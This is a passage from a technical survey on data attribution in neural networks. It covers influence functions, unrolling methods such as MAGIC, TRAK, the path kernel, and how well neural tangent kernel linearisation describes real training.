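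Belrose and Scherlis repeated the calculation for a convolutional network with 61,706 parameters, trained on MNIST with Adam. Most singular values were again very close to one. The derivative had 3.8 billion entries, and they could compute its singular values but not the corresponding directions.

### Tiny changes at the start of training

Larger networks can be far more sensitive to small parameter changes. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network with identical batches and randomness, but slightly altered one copy's parameters at a chosen step. One type of alteration was a rescaled gradient from an extra batch, which is much like the parameter change caused by skipping an example.

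The main measure was the loss barrier, the largest rise in training loss along the straight line between the two final networks, compared with the losses at its ends. A clear barrier means the two networks ended up in separate valleys of the loss. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce one. The same alterations had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training, or about 125 of 25,000 steps. Halfway through, only alterations as large as 10% of the initial weights still produced a barrier. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which an early perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ produced a substantial barrier and later ones had far less effect.

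Kwok and colleagues also show that the distance between the copies does not follow a linear prediction. The product of update matrices allows exponential growth, but they observed none during training. The curves for different sizes of alteration were also nearly indistinguishable, whereas in a linear regime a tenfold larger alteration would produce a tenfold larger distance. The hill between two valleys suggests a possible explanation, because growth there is exponential only at first, and displacements of different sizes end at the same distance from the hilltop.

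A longer warm-up (the period in which the learning rate rises from zero), larger batches, and a wider and shallower network all made the networks more stable, while Adam and weight decay made them less stable. Combining the wider network with a tenfold longer warm-up still didn't eliminate barriers after alterations at the start of training.

Networks already trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable than newly initialised ones. This fits the good results of unrolling on fine-tuned language models. But more pre-training did not always help. In BERT, a language model for classifying text, the longest pre-training led to the largest barriers on two of the five fine-tuning tasks.

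A barrier doesn't prove that attribution fails, because two networks in separate valleys may have similar losses on a given test example. Kwok and colleagues also didn't test any attribution method. But their results give little reason to expect the final parameters to change in proportion to the weight of an example in the first few batches.

### Predictions that fade with further training

Schioppa and colleagues observed exponential divergence. They took partly trained versions of BERT and of a ResNet for CIFAR-10, increased the weight of 16 training examples by ε, and continued training with the same batches as an unaltered run. The logarithm of the distance between the two runs, plotted against the sum of the learning rates, rose steeply and then more slowly. For BERT, a straight line fitted the slower phase well.

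This doesn't necessarily conflict with the slower growth that Hardt and colleagues and Kwok and colleagues measured. Schioppa and colleagues applied the extra weight at every step, and growth that is exponential in the sum of the learning rates is slower in the number of steps if the rate falls. The curves from Schioppa and colleagues also show that the response to ε wasn't linear, because the slope of the fitted line varied between 30 and 130 depending on ε. If the response were linear, changing ε would multiply every distance by the same number and leave the slope unchanged.

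They then tested how long influence scores stay accurate. They computed scores at a checkpoint for 32 training examples and 16 test examples, continued training with a slightly lower weight on each training example in turn, and correlated the scores with the changes in test loss after every step. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation never reached BERT's early level and declined steadily.

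Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of only a limited number of fine-tuning steps. Their experiment supports this for the methods they tested, TracIn and the inverse-Hessian formula, which use gradients and curvature only from the starting checkpoint. Part of the decline in accuracy must come from changes in the gradients and curvature during the original run. Unrolling accounts for these changes, so its accuracy should decline more slowly, but the study didn't test it.

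They also used influence scores over a short horizon to correct wrong predictions. They took the 50 training examples that most supported a wrong prediction, relabelled them with the correct label for the test example, and trained on them for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this succeeded much more often than relabelling random examples of the same class. For the ResNet, the success rate was only 2% higher.

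### Making training smoother

MAGIC predicted the effect of removing 1% of CIFAR-10 almost perfectly for a network trained from scratch, which is surprising if a single weight can change the course of a whole run. It succeeded partly because Ilyas and Engstrom restrict the method to smooth training algorithms, for which doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the output. Many standard training procedures lack this property, and Ilyas and Engstrom argue that no method that adds up the effects of single examples can work well for them.

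Engstrom and colleagues had run into the problem when they applied REPLAY to ordinary training and often obtained infinite derivatives. They developed a measure of smoothness, called metasmoothness, that requires three training runs and no derivatives. Let f(z) be the output of a model trained with settings z, such as the weights or pixels of the training examples. Move the settings twice by the same small amount h in a direction v, and calculate

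|f(z + 2hv) − 2f(z + hv) + f(z)| / h².

This is zero if the output changes by the same amount both times, and large if the change varies erratically.

For practical use, they replaced the output with the model's parameters and checked whether each parameter moved in the same direction both times. Agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as −1, and the score is the average of these values, weighted by the size of each parameter's net change. The best possible score is 1. For example, if one parameter rises twice, by 0.3 in all, and another rises and then falls, ending 0.1 from where it started, the score is (0.3 − 0.1)/0.4 = 0.5. The weighting makes the measure somewhat lenient, since a parameter that rises and then falls back to exactly where it started doesn't count.

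Engstrom and colleagues compared variants of a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise to the pixels of 1,000 training images. Standard variants scored poorly for smoothness. Batch size affected the score, and wider networks scored better. It was also crucial to scale down the network's final output and to place batch normalisation, which standardises the signals within a layer, before the non-linear units instead of after them. The smoothest variants were almost as accurate as the best ones.

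The score also predicted how useful the derivatives were. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter training images to raise the validation loss, and this worked better with smoother variants. Wider networks thus did better in both this study and Kwok and colleagues' study, although the first altered the data and the second altered the parameters.

### A full training run and short stretches of it

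*MathaMAGICal* tests most directly how far ahead the linear prediction holds. The researchers trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch, on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. The training problems included multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying, which was reserved for a test of 200 problems. The researchers applied MAGIC to the loss on problems of this held-out type and checked its scores by retraining without random subsets of the data.

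For an 86-million-parameter model trained for 30,518 steps, the vector carried backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.5%, it would exceed the largest 32-bit floating-point number after about 18,000 steps. Of the resulting scores, 44.7% were not finite numbers. The largest finite score was 5.5 × 10³⁰, the predicted change in loss from removing one block of 512 tokens. These values are enough to show that the linear prediction failed, without retraining the model to check it.

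Clipping the vector (scaling it down whenever it became too large) made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.17 with one seed and 0.22 with another. With 12 retrained models per seed, neither value was distinguishable from chance. Clipping also changes the balance between early and late examples, so the scores were no longer the exact derivative.

Changing the training did not solve the problem either. With a larger stabilising constant under the square root in Adam's update, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 189 after ordinary training. The researchers found no setting that let the model learn arithmetic and kept the scores stable for the full run.

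MAGIC worked much better over short stretches of training. The researchers continued training from saved checkpoints on further data and scored only the new steps. For the retraining test, they usually removed 1% of the new blocks.

| Parameters | Blocks per step | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 512 | 25 | .97 to .99 |
| 86 million | 128 | 100 | .85 |
| 86 million | 256 | 100 | .57 to .94 |
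| 86 million | 256 | 200 | .28 |
| 86 million | 256 | 400 | −.08 |
| 152 million | 512 | 100 | .86 to .99 |

With 256 blocks per step, the LDS fell from at least 0.57 over 100 steps to about zero over 400. The first-order prediction had become inaccurate long before the numbers could overflow, since growth of 0.5% per step enlarges the vector only about sevenfold over 400 steps. The exact horizon remains unclear. Longer stretches processed more data, and across all the experiments, smaller batches usually went with more steps, so the researchers don't name either as the main cause.

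The four stretches for the larger model began when it could solve 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the 200 test problems. The median scores for these stretches were 0.99, 0.86, 0.99 and 0.99, so predictions were least accurate in the second stretch, when the skill was just appearing. These results concern the loss on the test problems. The number of correct answers changed little within the stretches whose end points the researchers tested.

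Following each step was necessary even over such short horizons. The researchers also scored the blocks by the inner product of their gradients with the test gradient at the first checkpoint, which is TracIn with a single checkpoint. In six of the stretches, these scores had an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC.

The scores applied only to the run they came from. Rank correlations between scores for the same blocks ranged from −0.01 to 0.09 across runs that differed in batch size, optimiser or the stabilising constant, and from 0.00 to 0.08 across seeds. A block that helped in one run was therefore hardly more likely than any other to help in the next. This is consistent with small differences sending runs along separate paths, but the researchers didn't test whether averaging over many seeds would reveal a stable effect for each block.

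Patterns across types of data did carry over. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, single arithmetic facts, descriptions in words, and computer code. During most of the larger model's learning, worked examples and single facts were about two to three times as common among the 5% most helpful blocks as in the data overall. They were similarly common among the 5% most harmful blocks, so these formats had strong effects in both directions and did not necessarily help overall.

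To measure each format's overall benefit, the researchers removed one format at a time and trained for eight epochs from the point where the skill first appeared. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when the same number of random blocks was removed. It solved 126 without single facts, 139 without code, and 144 without descriptions in words. The formats rank in the same order by their share of the most helpful blocks, but removing a whole format for eight epochs is far too large a change for a first-order prediction to cover. The result for worked examples also has a simpler explanation, since no other format matched the layout of the test problems.

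## Linear dynamics in the neural tangent kernel limit

Linear predictions fail over many training steps because the curvature of the loss changes as the parameters move. If a network's output were a linear function of its parameters, squared error would have the same Hessian everywhere, and a formula would give the exact effect of removing an example after any number of steps. Very wide networks come close to this linearity under certain conditions.

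### Two ways of linearising training

The product formula takes the original run as it was, however far the parameters travelled. It linearises only the small deviation between that run and the run without an example, and it does so again at every step. The theory of wide networks linearises the network itself, once. It replaces the output f(x, θ) on an input x with a first-order Taylor expansion around the initial parameters θ₀:

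f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

This linearised network is accurate only if the parameters stay close to θ₀ throughout training, whereas the product formula is accurate as long as the deviation stays small.

Suppose a model with one parameter outputs θ² − 1, starts at θ = 1 and is trained to output 3. Training takes θ to 2. The linearised model outputs 2(θ − 1), so it reaches the target at θ = 2.5, where the real model would output 5.25. With the loss ½(output − 3)², the linearised model's loss has curvature 4 everywhere, while the real model's loss has curvature 16 at the end of training. At a learning rate of 0.01, a small displacement of θ near the end of training shrinks by 16% per step, as the product formula predicts, but by only 4% in the linearised model.

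The linearised network predicts the whole of training from the initial parameters, whereas the product formula needs the parameters from every step of a real run. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) combines the two by linearising the network again at each step of the real run and adding up the changes in output. This method approximated trained networks orders of magnitude more accurately than a single expansion around the initial parameters.

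### How a linearised network learns

Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the network's output on each of the N training examples, taken at the initial parameters. Let e be the list of errors, output minus target. For the average of ½(error)², the gradient of the loss is Jᵀe/N. A full-batch step therefore changes the parameters by −(η/N)Jᵀe. Because the outputs are linear in the parameters, the same step changes them by −(η/N)JJᵀe. Writing K for JJᵀ gives

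eₜ₊₁ = (I − ηK/N) eₜ, and after m steps eₘ = (I − ηK/N)ᵐ e₀.

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Each entry is the inner product of the output gradients on two training examples, and it measures how much a step that changes one output also changes the other.

The Hessian is JᵀJ/N at every step, so the update matrix I − ηJᵀJ/N is constant. JᵀJ and K have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so we can track the N errors instead of the parameters. With 1,000 examples, K has a million entries, however many parameters the network has.

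Adding up the steps, with the same geometric series as for any fixed Hessian, gives the total change in the parameters:

θₘ − θ₀ = −JᵀK⁻¹ (I − (I − ηK/N)ᵐ) e₀.

This formula requires an invertible K, and so at least as many parameters as examples. It drops the earlier closed form's assumption that each example's gradient stays fixed, so the gradients can shrink as the network fits the data. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives the version for infinitely small steps, where a matrix exponential replaces the power.

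Over the whole run, the parameters change by a sum over training examples, Σ aᵢ∇f(xᵢ), and the output on any input x changes by Σ aᵢk(x, xᵢ), where k(x, xᵢ) is the inner product of ∇f(x) and ∇f(xᵢ). The coefficient aᵢ is −η/N times the sum of the errors on example i over all the steps. It describes how much the example contributed to the run. Removing the example would generally have a different effect from subtracting its contribution, because the other coefficients would also change.

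### Leaving out one example

Removing example j means deleting its row and column from K and its entry from e₀, while still dividing by N. The closed form then describes the run without j exactly, for any number of steps. Groups of examples can be removed in the same way. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020) derives a formula of this kind to make a network forget part of its training data. The formula gives the change from the trained parameters to those that training without the unwanted data would have produced. It assumes squared error and linearises around pre-trained parameters, on the grounds that fine-tuning does not move them far.

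After long training, a network with an invertible K fits every target exactly, and the effect of removal becomes simpler. Let r be the error on example j of a network trained without it. If the target of j had happened to equal that network's output, including j would have made no difference to the final network. The final outputs are linear in the targets, so removing j changes the output on x by

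αⱼ(x) · r, with r = [K⁻¹e₀]ⱼ / [K⁻¹]ⱼⱼ.

Here αⱼ(x) is the rate at which the final output on x changes with the target of training example j. Computing it doesn't require a second training run, because it is entry j of K⁻¹k(x), where k(x) lists the inner products between the gradient on x and the gradients on the training examples.

Many analyses add a penalty of strength λ on the distance from the initial parameters, which replaces K with K + λI when the loss is a sum over examples. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, use the formula

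r = (error on j after training with j) / (1 − Aⱼⱼ), with A = K(K + λI)⁻¹.

Aⱼⱼ is the leverage of example j, so this is Cook's correction in kernel form. They trace it to Stone (1974) and use it to estimate how well wide networks will do on new data. *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) credits the version for a linear model's coefficients to Miller (1974). As λ goes to zero, every example's leverage approaches 1 and its training error approaches zero, but the ratio of the training error to 1 − Aⱼⱼ stays finite and approaches the r given above.

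### A case with two examples

Let the output gradient be (1, 0) on example A and (0.6, 0.8) on example B. K then has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere. Both outputs start at 0, both targets are 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The two errors are always equal and shrink by 8% per step. If we train without B, the error on A shrinks by 5% per step, and the output on B is always 0.6 times the output on A.

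The table shows the output on B. The last column gives the first-order prediction of the effect of removing B, calculated with the sum formula from unrolling.

| Steps | Trained on both | Trained without B | True effect | First-order prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.030 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| 10 | 0.566 | 0.241 | −0.325 | −0.253 |
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.554 | −0.431 | −0.092 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.600 | −0.400 | −0.003 |

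The leave-one-out formula gives the final effect directly. Both entries of K⁻¹e₀ are −0.625, and the diagonal entry of K⁻¹ for B is 1.5625, so r = −0.625/1.5625 = −0.4.

The first-order prediction fades to zero even though the model is linear. Reducing the weight of B from 1 to 0.99 only makes the network learn it slightly more slowly, and the network still ends up fitting both examples. Only a weight of exactly zero changes the final network. The derivative with respect to the weight therefore does not predict the effect of removal once an overparameterised network has fully fitted its data with squared error. The recursion that Luo et al. and Shi et al. use to correct for repeated removals is exact here because the loss is quadratic.

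The coefficients also differ from the effects of removing examples. In the long run, both coefficients approach 0.625. Of the final output of 1 on B, B itself contributes 0.625 and A contributes 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375. Training without B lowers this output by only 0.4, because A's coefficient then rises to 1.

### What the width theorems prove

In a real network the output gradients change during training, and K changes with them. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel and proved two results about fully connected networks as their hidden layers become infinitely wide:

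- At initialisation, the kernel converges to a fixed limit. The limit depends on the depth, the non-linear function in the units and the variance of the initial parameters, but not on the random draw.
- During training over a fixed length of time, the kernel stays at this limit. The proof assumes infinitely small steps, a smooth non-linear function, and a total training signal that stays bounded as the width grows.

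Both results depend on how the network is scaled. Jacot and colleagues draw all parameters from a standard normal distribution and divide the weighted sum entering each unit by the square root of the number of units in the previous layer.

A network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units shows why this scaling keeps the kernel constant. The output is the sum of the units' contributions divided by 100, so its derivative with respect to a typical weight is around 0.01, and training moves each weight by about that much. Each unit then changes the output by around 0.0001, which adds up to about 1 over all 10,000 units. But no unit has changed by more than about 1%, so the gradients and the kernel barely change.

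Lee and colleagues extended the result to gradient descent with steps of ordinary size and to the parameters themselves. For squared error, they proved that the outputs of the network and of its linearised version stay within a distance proportional to 1/√width of each other, for the whole of training and with high probability over the initial parameters. A hundredfold increase in width therefore makes the bound ten times smaller. The limiting kernel must have only positive eigenvalues, and the learning rate must stay below

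2N / (κ₁ + κ₂),

where κ₁ and κ₂ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. (Lee and colleagues use the total loss instead of the average, so N does not appear in their version.) Gradient descent on the linearised network diverges above 2N/κ₂, so the theorem allows almost every stable learning rate if κ₁ is small. In the usual parameterisation, without the extra scaling factors, the learning rate must also fall in proportion to the width.

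The Hessian of the linearised network stays constant during training, so the theorem does not describe a network whose sharpness rises to 2/η, however wide that network is.

The theorem also holds the training set fixed while the width grows. A related proof by Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, requires a width that grows at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of examples when everything else is fixed. Doubling the data therefore multiplies the required width by more than a thousand. The proof shows only that this width is sufficient, and much narrower networks may also behave almost linearly.

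### Output scale and the lazy regime

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that width is not the real cause of linear behaviour. They call training lazy if the parameters follow almost the same path as those of the linearised model until training stops. For squared error, this happens when

(distance from the initial output to the target) × (size of the second derivatives) / (size of the first derivatives)²

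is much smaller than 1. The derivatives are those of the model's output at the initial parameters. The condition means that the model can reach the target before its gradients have changed much.

Multiplying the output by a constant α multiplies both kinds of derivative by α. If the initial output is zero, the distance to the target stays the same, and the whole expression shrinks in proportion to 1/α. Scaling up the output can therefore make almost any smooth model lazy.

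The model with output θ² − 1 shows this with a single parameter. For the target 3, the expression equals 1.5, and training quadruples the kernel. If the output is 100(θ² − 1) instead, the expression falls to 0.015 and the kernel rises by only 3%. Training then ends at θ = 1.0149, and the linearised model predicts 1.0150.

Chizat and colleagues prove that, over a fixed training time, the parameters move a distance of order 1/α and stay within order 1/α² of the linearised path. For a general loss, the constants in these bounds grow exponentially with training time, as in the worst cases for unrolling. For squared error, the bound on the difference in outputs grows only with the square of the number of steps.

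Width matters because common parameterisations scale the output by a factor that depends on it. In a network with one hidden layer, dividing the summed output by the square root of the width leads to lazy training as the width grows. Dividing by the width instead leads to the mean-field limit, in which the units' weights and the kernel keep changing. Larger initial weights also make training lazier, provided the initial output remains small.

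Lazy training makes attribution easier, but it can make the model less accurate. In experiments by Chizat and colleagues, convolutional networks performed worse as their training became lazier.

### Cross-entropy loss

Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. With two classes, the network's output f is a logit, which a curved function turns into a probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). The linearised network then follows

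fₜ₊₁ = fₜ − (η/N) K (pₜ − y),

where y is 1 for one class and 0 for the other. Because p is not linear in f, the steps no longer add up to a closed form. Lee and colleagues solve the corresponding equation numerically.

The curvature also changes during training, even when K is constant, because each example contributes to the Hessian in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 for a prediction made with 99% confidence. If all predictions become that confident, a displacement fades about 25 times more slowly than at the start. Unrolling a linearised classifier therefore still requires a product of different update matrices.

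Cross-entropy may also have no finite optimum. If the network can classify all training examples correctly, making its logits larger always lowers the loss, so the parameters keep moving away from their initial values. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) proves that at any finite width, the network's kernel on the training examples eventually moves away from the infinite-width limit. Even a wide classifier that behaves linearly for a long time will eventually stop doing so. This doesn't contradict the result of Jacot and colleagues, who fix the training time and then let the width grow.

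*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) avoids the problem by modifying the optimisation landscape so that the kernel stays effectively constant throughout training. The result applies to classifiers trained this way.

### Influence in very wide networks

Zhang and Zhang used the kernel formula to predict the effect of removing an example from a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They trained only the first layer, with squared error and a penalty on the distance from the initial parameters. For inputs x and x′ of length 1, the infinite-width kernel of this network is

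k(x, x′) = x·x′ (π − arccos(x·x′)) / 2π.

It equals 0.5 for identical inputs and 0 for perpendicular ones. The predictions therefore depend only on the inputs and their targets, not on a trained network.

Zhang and Zhang proved that the predicted effect on test loss becomes arbitrarily accurate as the width grows, and compared the predictions with leave-one-out retraining. When they increased the width from 10,000 to 80,000 units, the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.97 on MNIST and from 0.86 to 0.96 on CIFAR-10. These correlations are far higher than is usual for influence functions, but the set-up was chosen to match the theory. Their plots of predicted against actual effects also cover only the 40 most influential training examples, where agreement is easier to achieve.

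They used the same theory to explain why the inverse-Hessian formula often fails. In the infinite-width limit, the formula estimates the change in test loss as

αⱼ(x) × (error on the test example) × (error on j after training with j).

The main term of the true change contains the error on j after training *without* j, while the estimate uses the error after training with j. The two errors differ by the leverage factor 1 − Aⱼⱼ. With a weak penalty, the network fits j almost perfectly, so the estimate is close to zero although the true effect may be large. This is the same failure as in the case with two examples. Zhang and Zhang also found that the accuracy of the formula depends on how densely the training data surround the example. Leverage may explain this, since an example with many close neighbours has less leverage.

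### TRAK and the kernel after training

TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel), the method of Park and colleagues, linearises the network around its final parameters instead of its initial ones. The after kernel is the tangent kernel at the end of training, so the gradients reflect what the network has learned. The approximation allows the parameters to move far during training, but it requires that removing an example change their final values only slightly.

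The method works as follows:

1. For each example, define the output as f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. The cross-entropy loss then equals log(1 + exp(−f)), even with many classes.
2. Linearise f around the final parameters. This turns the network into a logistic regression whose inputs are the output gradients.
3. Compress each gradient with a random projection, for example to 4,000 numbers. Write φ for the result and Φ for the matrix of all the compressed training gradients.
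4. Score training example j for a test example x by φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φⱼ (1 − pⱼ). This is a Newton step for removing j from the logistic regression, without the leverage factor and the weights p(1 − p), which made little difference in tests.
5. Combine the results from several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, and set small scores to zero.

The score estimates how much f would fall on the test example if training example j were removed. Park and colleagues note that the formula for a single network is also an influence function that uses the Gauss-Newton matrix.

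One of their tests supports linearising late in training. They computed scores from CIFAR-10 networks trained for different numbers of epochs. The LDS rose from 0.10 after one epoch to 0.20 after five and 0.31 after 25, so gradients from later in training predicted the results of retraining much better.

Park and colleagues also applied TRAK to a language model with 300 million parameters, fine-tuned on short texts that state facts. Removing the texts with the highest scores and retraining lowered the model's accuracy on the corresponding questions by 34%, compared with only 12% when the texts that stated the facts were removed. This may be because the model combines several texts to answer a question, or learns from sentences with a similar structure.

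Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analysed how much error each step of TRAK adds in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*. The Newton step is nearly harmless because, as the dataset grows, its error shrinks faster than the effect being estimated. The error from linearisation can be as large as the effect, and projection adds substantial error when it compresses the gradients strongly. TRAK therefore doesn't preserve the exact ranking of the training examples, but it still separates those with a large influence from those with a small one. The main theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, whereas very wide networks have more.

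### The path kernel

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, writes the final output as a sum over training examples without assuming that the kernel stays constant. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with stored training examples and adding up their weighted contributions. For gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the chain rule gives

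final output on x = initial output on x − Σ ∫ Lᵢ(t) kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt,

where Lᵢ(t) is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output, and kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t. The path kernel is the integral of kₜ over the whole run. If kₜ is constant and the loss is squared error, the formula reduces to the sum for the linearised network. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) restates the theorem and extends it to learning rates that change during training.

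The formula is exact for any differentiable model, wide or narrow, but it can only be evaluated after training, because the path kernel requires the parameters from the entire run, which depend on the training data. The weight of each training example also depends on the input x, so, as Domingos acknowledges, the result is not a kernel machine in the usual sense.

The theorem holds both for networks whose gradients stay fixed during training and for those whose gradients change completely, so it can't show which of the two describes real networks. It therefore gives no reason to doubt the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of the data, although Domingos concludes that it does.

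If the output is the loss on a test example, each training example's term in the path-kernel sum is, up to sign, the continuous-time version of its TracIn score. Path-kernel scores can therefore differ from the effects of removing training examples, as TracIn scores can.

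## Tests of the neural tangent kernel account on trained networks

The width theorems do not establish how wide a network must be in practice, or whether it behaves linearly at the learning rates developers use. Researchers test this by making a linearised copy of a network at its initial parameters, training both on the same data and comparing them.

### Wide networks and their linearised copies

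In 2019, Lee and colleagues found close agreement between trained networks and their linearised copies. One network, with five hidden layers of 2,048 ReLU units each, was trained to distinguish horses from planes on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using squared error and full-batch gradient descent. The closed-form solution for its linearised copy closely reproduced the network's outputs, its loss and even the paths of individual weights. Under SGD with momentum, a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer also matched its linearised copy in loss and accuracy on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

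The kernel calculated from a network's own initial gradients predicted its training better than the infinite-width kernel did. The gap between those two kernels shrinks as 1/√width, while the change in the network's kernel during training shrank roughly as 1/width.

The match between the network and its linearised copy worsened as the dataset grew from 32 to 4,096 examples, although wider networks made up for this. With cross-entropy, their outputs drifted apart late in training, and sooner in narrow networks. Lee and colleagues also kept the learning rates low enough for training to stay close to the path of infinitely small steps. They concluded that a surprising number of realistic networks may train in the linear regime, but later experiments with standard training settings contradict this.

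### How fast the kernel changes

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the kernel of a ResNet-20 during ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured the distance between two kernels as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their matrices, treated as vectors. By this measure, the kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs. It then changed at a slow, steady rate until training ended, even when the learning rate stayed constant.

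To see how much these changes matter, Fort and colleagues trained the network normally up to a chosen epoch, linearised it there, and trained only the linearised version from then on. Linearising after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the test error from linearising at the start. Linearising between epochs 30 and 90 gave about the same error as 200 epochs of ordinary training. This comparison slightly favours the linearised networks, because the researchers stopped training each one when its test error was lowest.

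Large training steps explain only part of the gap. Fort and colleagues also continued ordinary training from the same epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1. The real network still outperformed the linearised one if they switched to the lower rate during the first few epochs, but the two did about equally well if they switched later. A kernel taken after the first few epochs can therefore describe training from that point at the lower rate, but not at the usual rate.

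The rapid change happened during the same period in which small differences determine where a run ends. Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies on different batches. When they made the copies after the first two or three epochs, the final networks had almost no error barrier between them. This agrees with Kwok and colleagues' later measurements of sensitivity to early alterations.

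Parameters that give a linearised network a low error can also fail in the original network. When Fort and colleagues put the parameters of a trained linearised wide residual network back into the original network, its accuracy did not improve. Attribution formulas based on linearised training predict changes in the parameters, so a match in accuracy between the linearised and original networks is, on its own, weak evidence for them.

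### Learning rates beyond the linear regime

With squared error, gradient descent on a linearised network diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the largest eigenvalue of K/N at the start of training. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) showed that real networks can train successfully above this limit.

Their simplest model has one hidden layer of n units without a non-linearity, a single training input of 1 and a target of 0. Its kernel is one number, λ. The output f and the kernel follow the exact equations

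fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/n) fₜ

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4).

If n is infinite, the kernel never changes. Suppose instead that n is 1,000, the kernel starts at 2, the output starts at 1 and the learning rate is 1.5, above the limit of 1. The linearised output doubles in size at every step and reaches 128 after seven steps. The real output also nearly doubles in size at each step at first, and reaches a size of 19 after five steps. By then f²/n is large enough to shrink the kernel. After seven steps the kernel is 0.22 and the output is 2.7, and training then converges.

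Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult phase. At the edge of stability, by contrast, the curvature starts below 2/η and rises to it. The maximum learning rate for training was 4/λ₀ in the simple model and about 12/λ₀ in networks with ReLU units. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) also gives 2/λ₀ as the boundary of the kernel regime and says the transition sharpens as the width grows.

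Lewkowycz and colleagues found that learning rates in the catapult phase often gave the best accuracy. These rates did best in every case they tested with a fixed number of steps, but fixing the number of steps puts low rates at a disadvantage. When every run had the same product of steps and learning rate, a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 still did best at learning rates above 2/λ₀, while a simpler convolutional network did about equally well at all stable rates.

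Training can become linear again after the catapult. When a network with one hidden layer was trained on 512 MNIST digits, a copy linearised after ten steps matched its accuracy at learning rates up to about 4/λ₀. But the real network did best near 12/λ₀, where the copy no longer matched it.

Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, isolated the effect of the training settings by training one architecture in four ways. The network had a single hidden layer of 1,500 units, and they trained it on 2,000 synthetic examples.

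| Training | Learning rate | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised network | – | 0.32 |
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | 0.36 |
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| SGD | 22 | 0.24 |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.21 |

In the two runs with the higher errors, the overall distribution of the kernel's eigenvalues hardly changed. SGD at the high rate produced one eigenvalue far above the rest, and Adam produced many large ones. The same network's kernel can therefore stay close to its initial state or move far from it, depending on the optimiser and the learning rate.

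### Tasks that favour one or the other

Real networks don't always outperform their linearised versions. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, compared the two on tasks with different kinds of labels, using a small fully connected network, LeNet (a small convolutional network) and a ResNet-18.

In one set of tasks, the label of each CIFAR-10 image was the sign of its entry in an eigenvector of the initial kernel. According to the closed form, a linearised network learns eigenvectors with large eigenvalues fastest. Both the real and the linearised networks became less accurate as the eigenvalue decreased, but the linearised networks were clearly more accurate than the real ones.

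The result reversed when the labels followed a linear rule applied to synthetic inputs, with the real convolutional networks doing much better. The initial kernel still predicted which rules were easier to learn, so it can rank tasks by difficulty even when it poorly predicts how well a network will do on them.

On a more natural task, separating the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the other five, some real networks had a large advantage over their linear approximations, but mostly with large training sets. With little data, the parameters moved less, so the linear approximation remained more accurate.

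Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also measured how well the kernel matched the labels of this two-class task. They wrote the labels as a vector of +1s and −1s and calculated the share of the vector's length that lay in the space spanned by the kernel's 50 leading eigenvectors.

| Network | Share at the start | Share after training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 26% | 64% | 68% |
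| LeNet | 26% | 83% | 75% |
| ResNet-18 | 23% | 97% | 81% |

A kernel matches the labels well if its entries tend to be positive for pairs of images in the same class and negative for pairs in different classes. A training step on one image then also pushes the outputs on other images towards their correct labels. The similarities learned during training are mostly missing from the initial kernel, and they affect which training images matter for a prediction.

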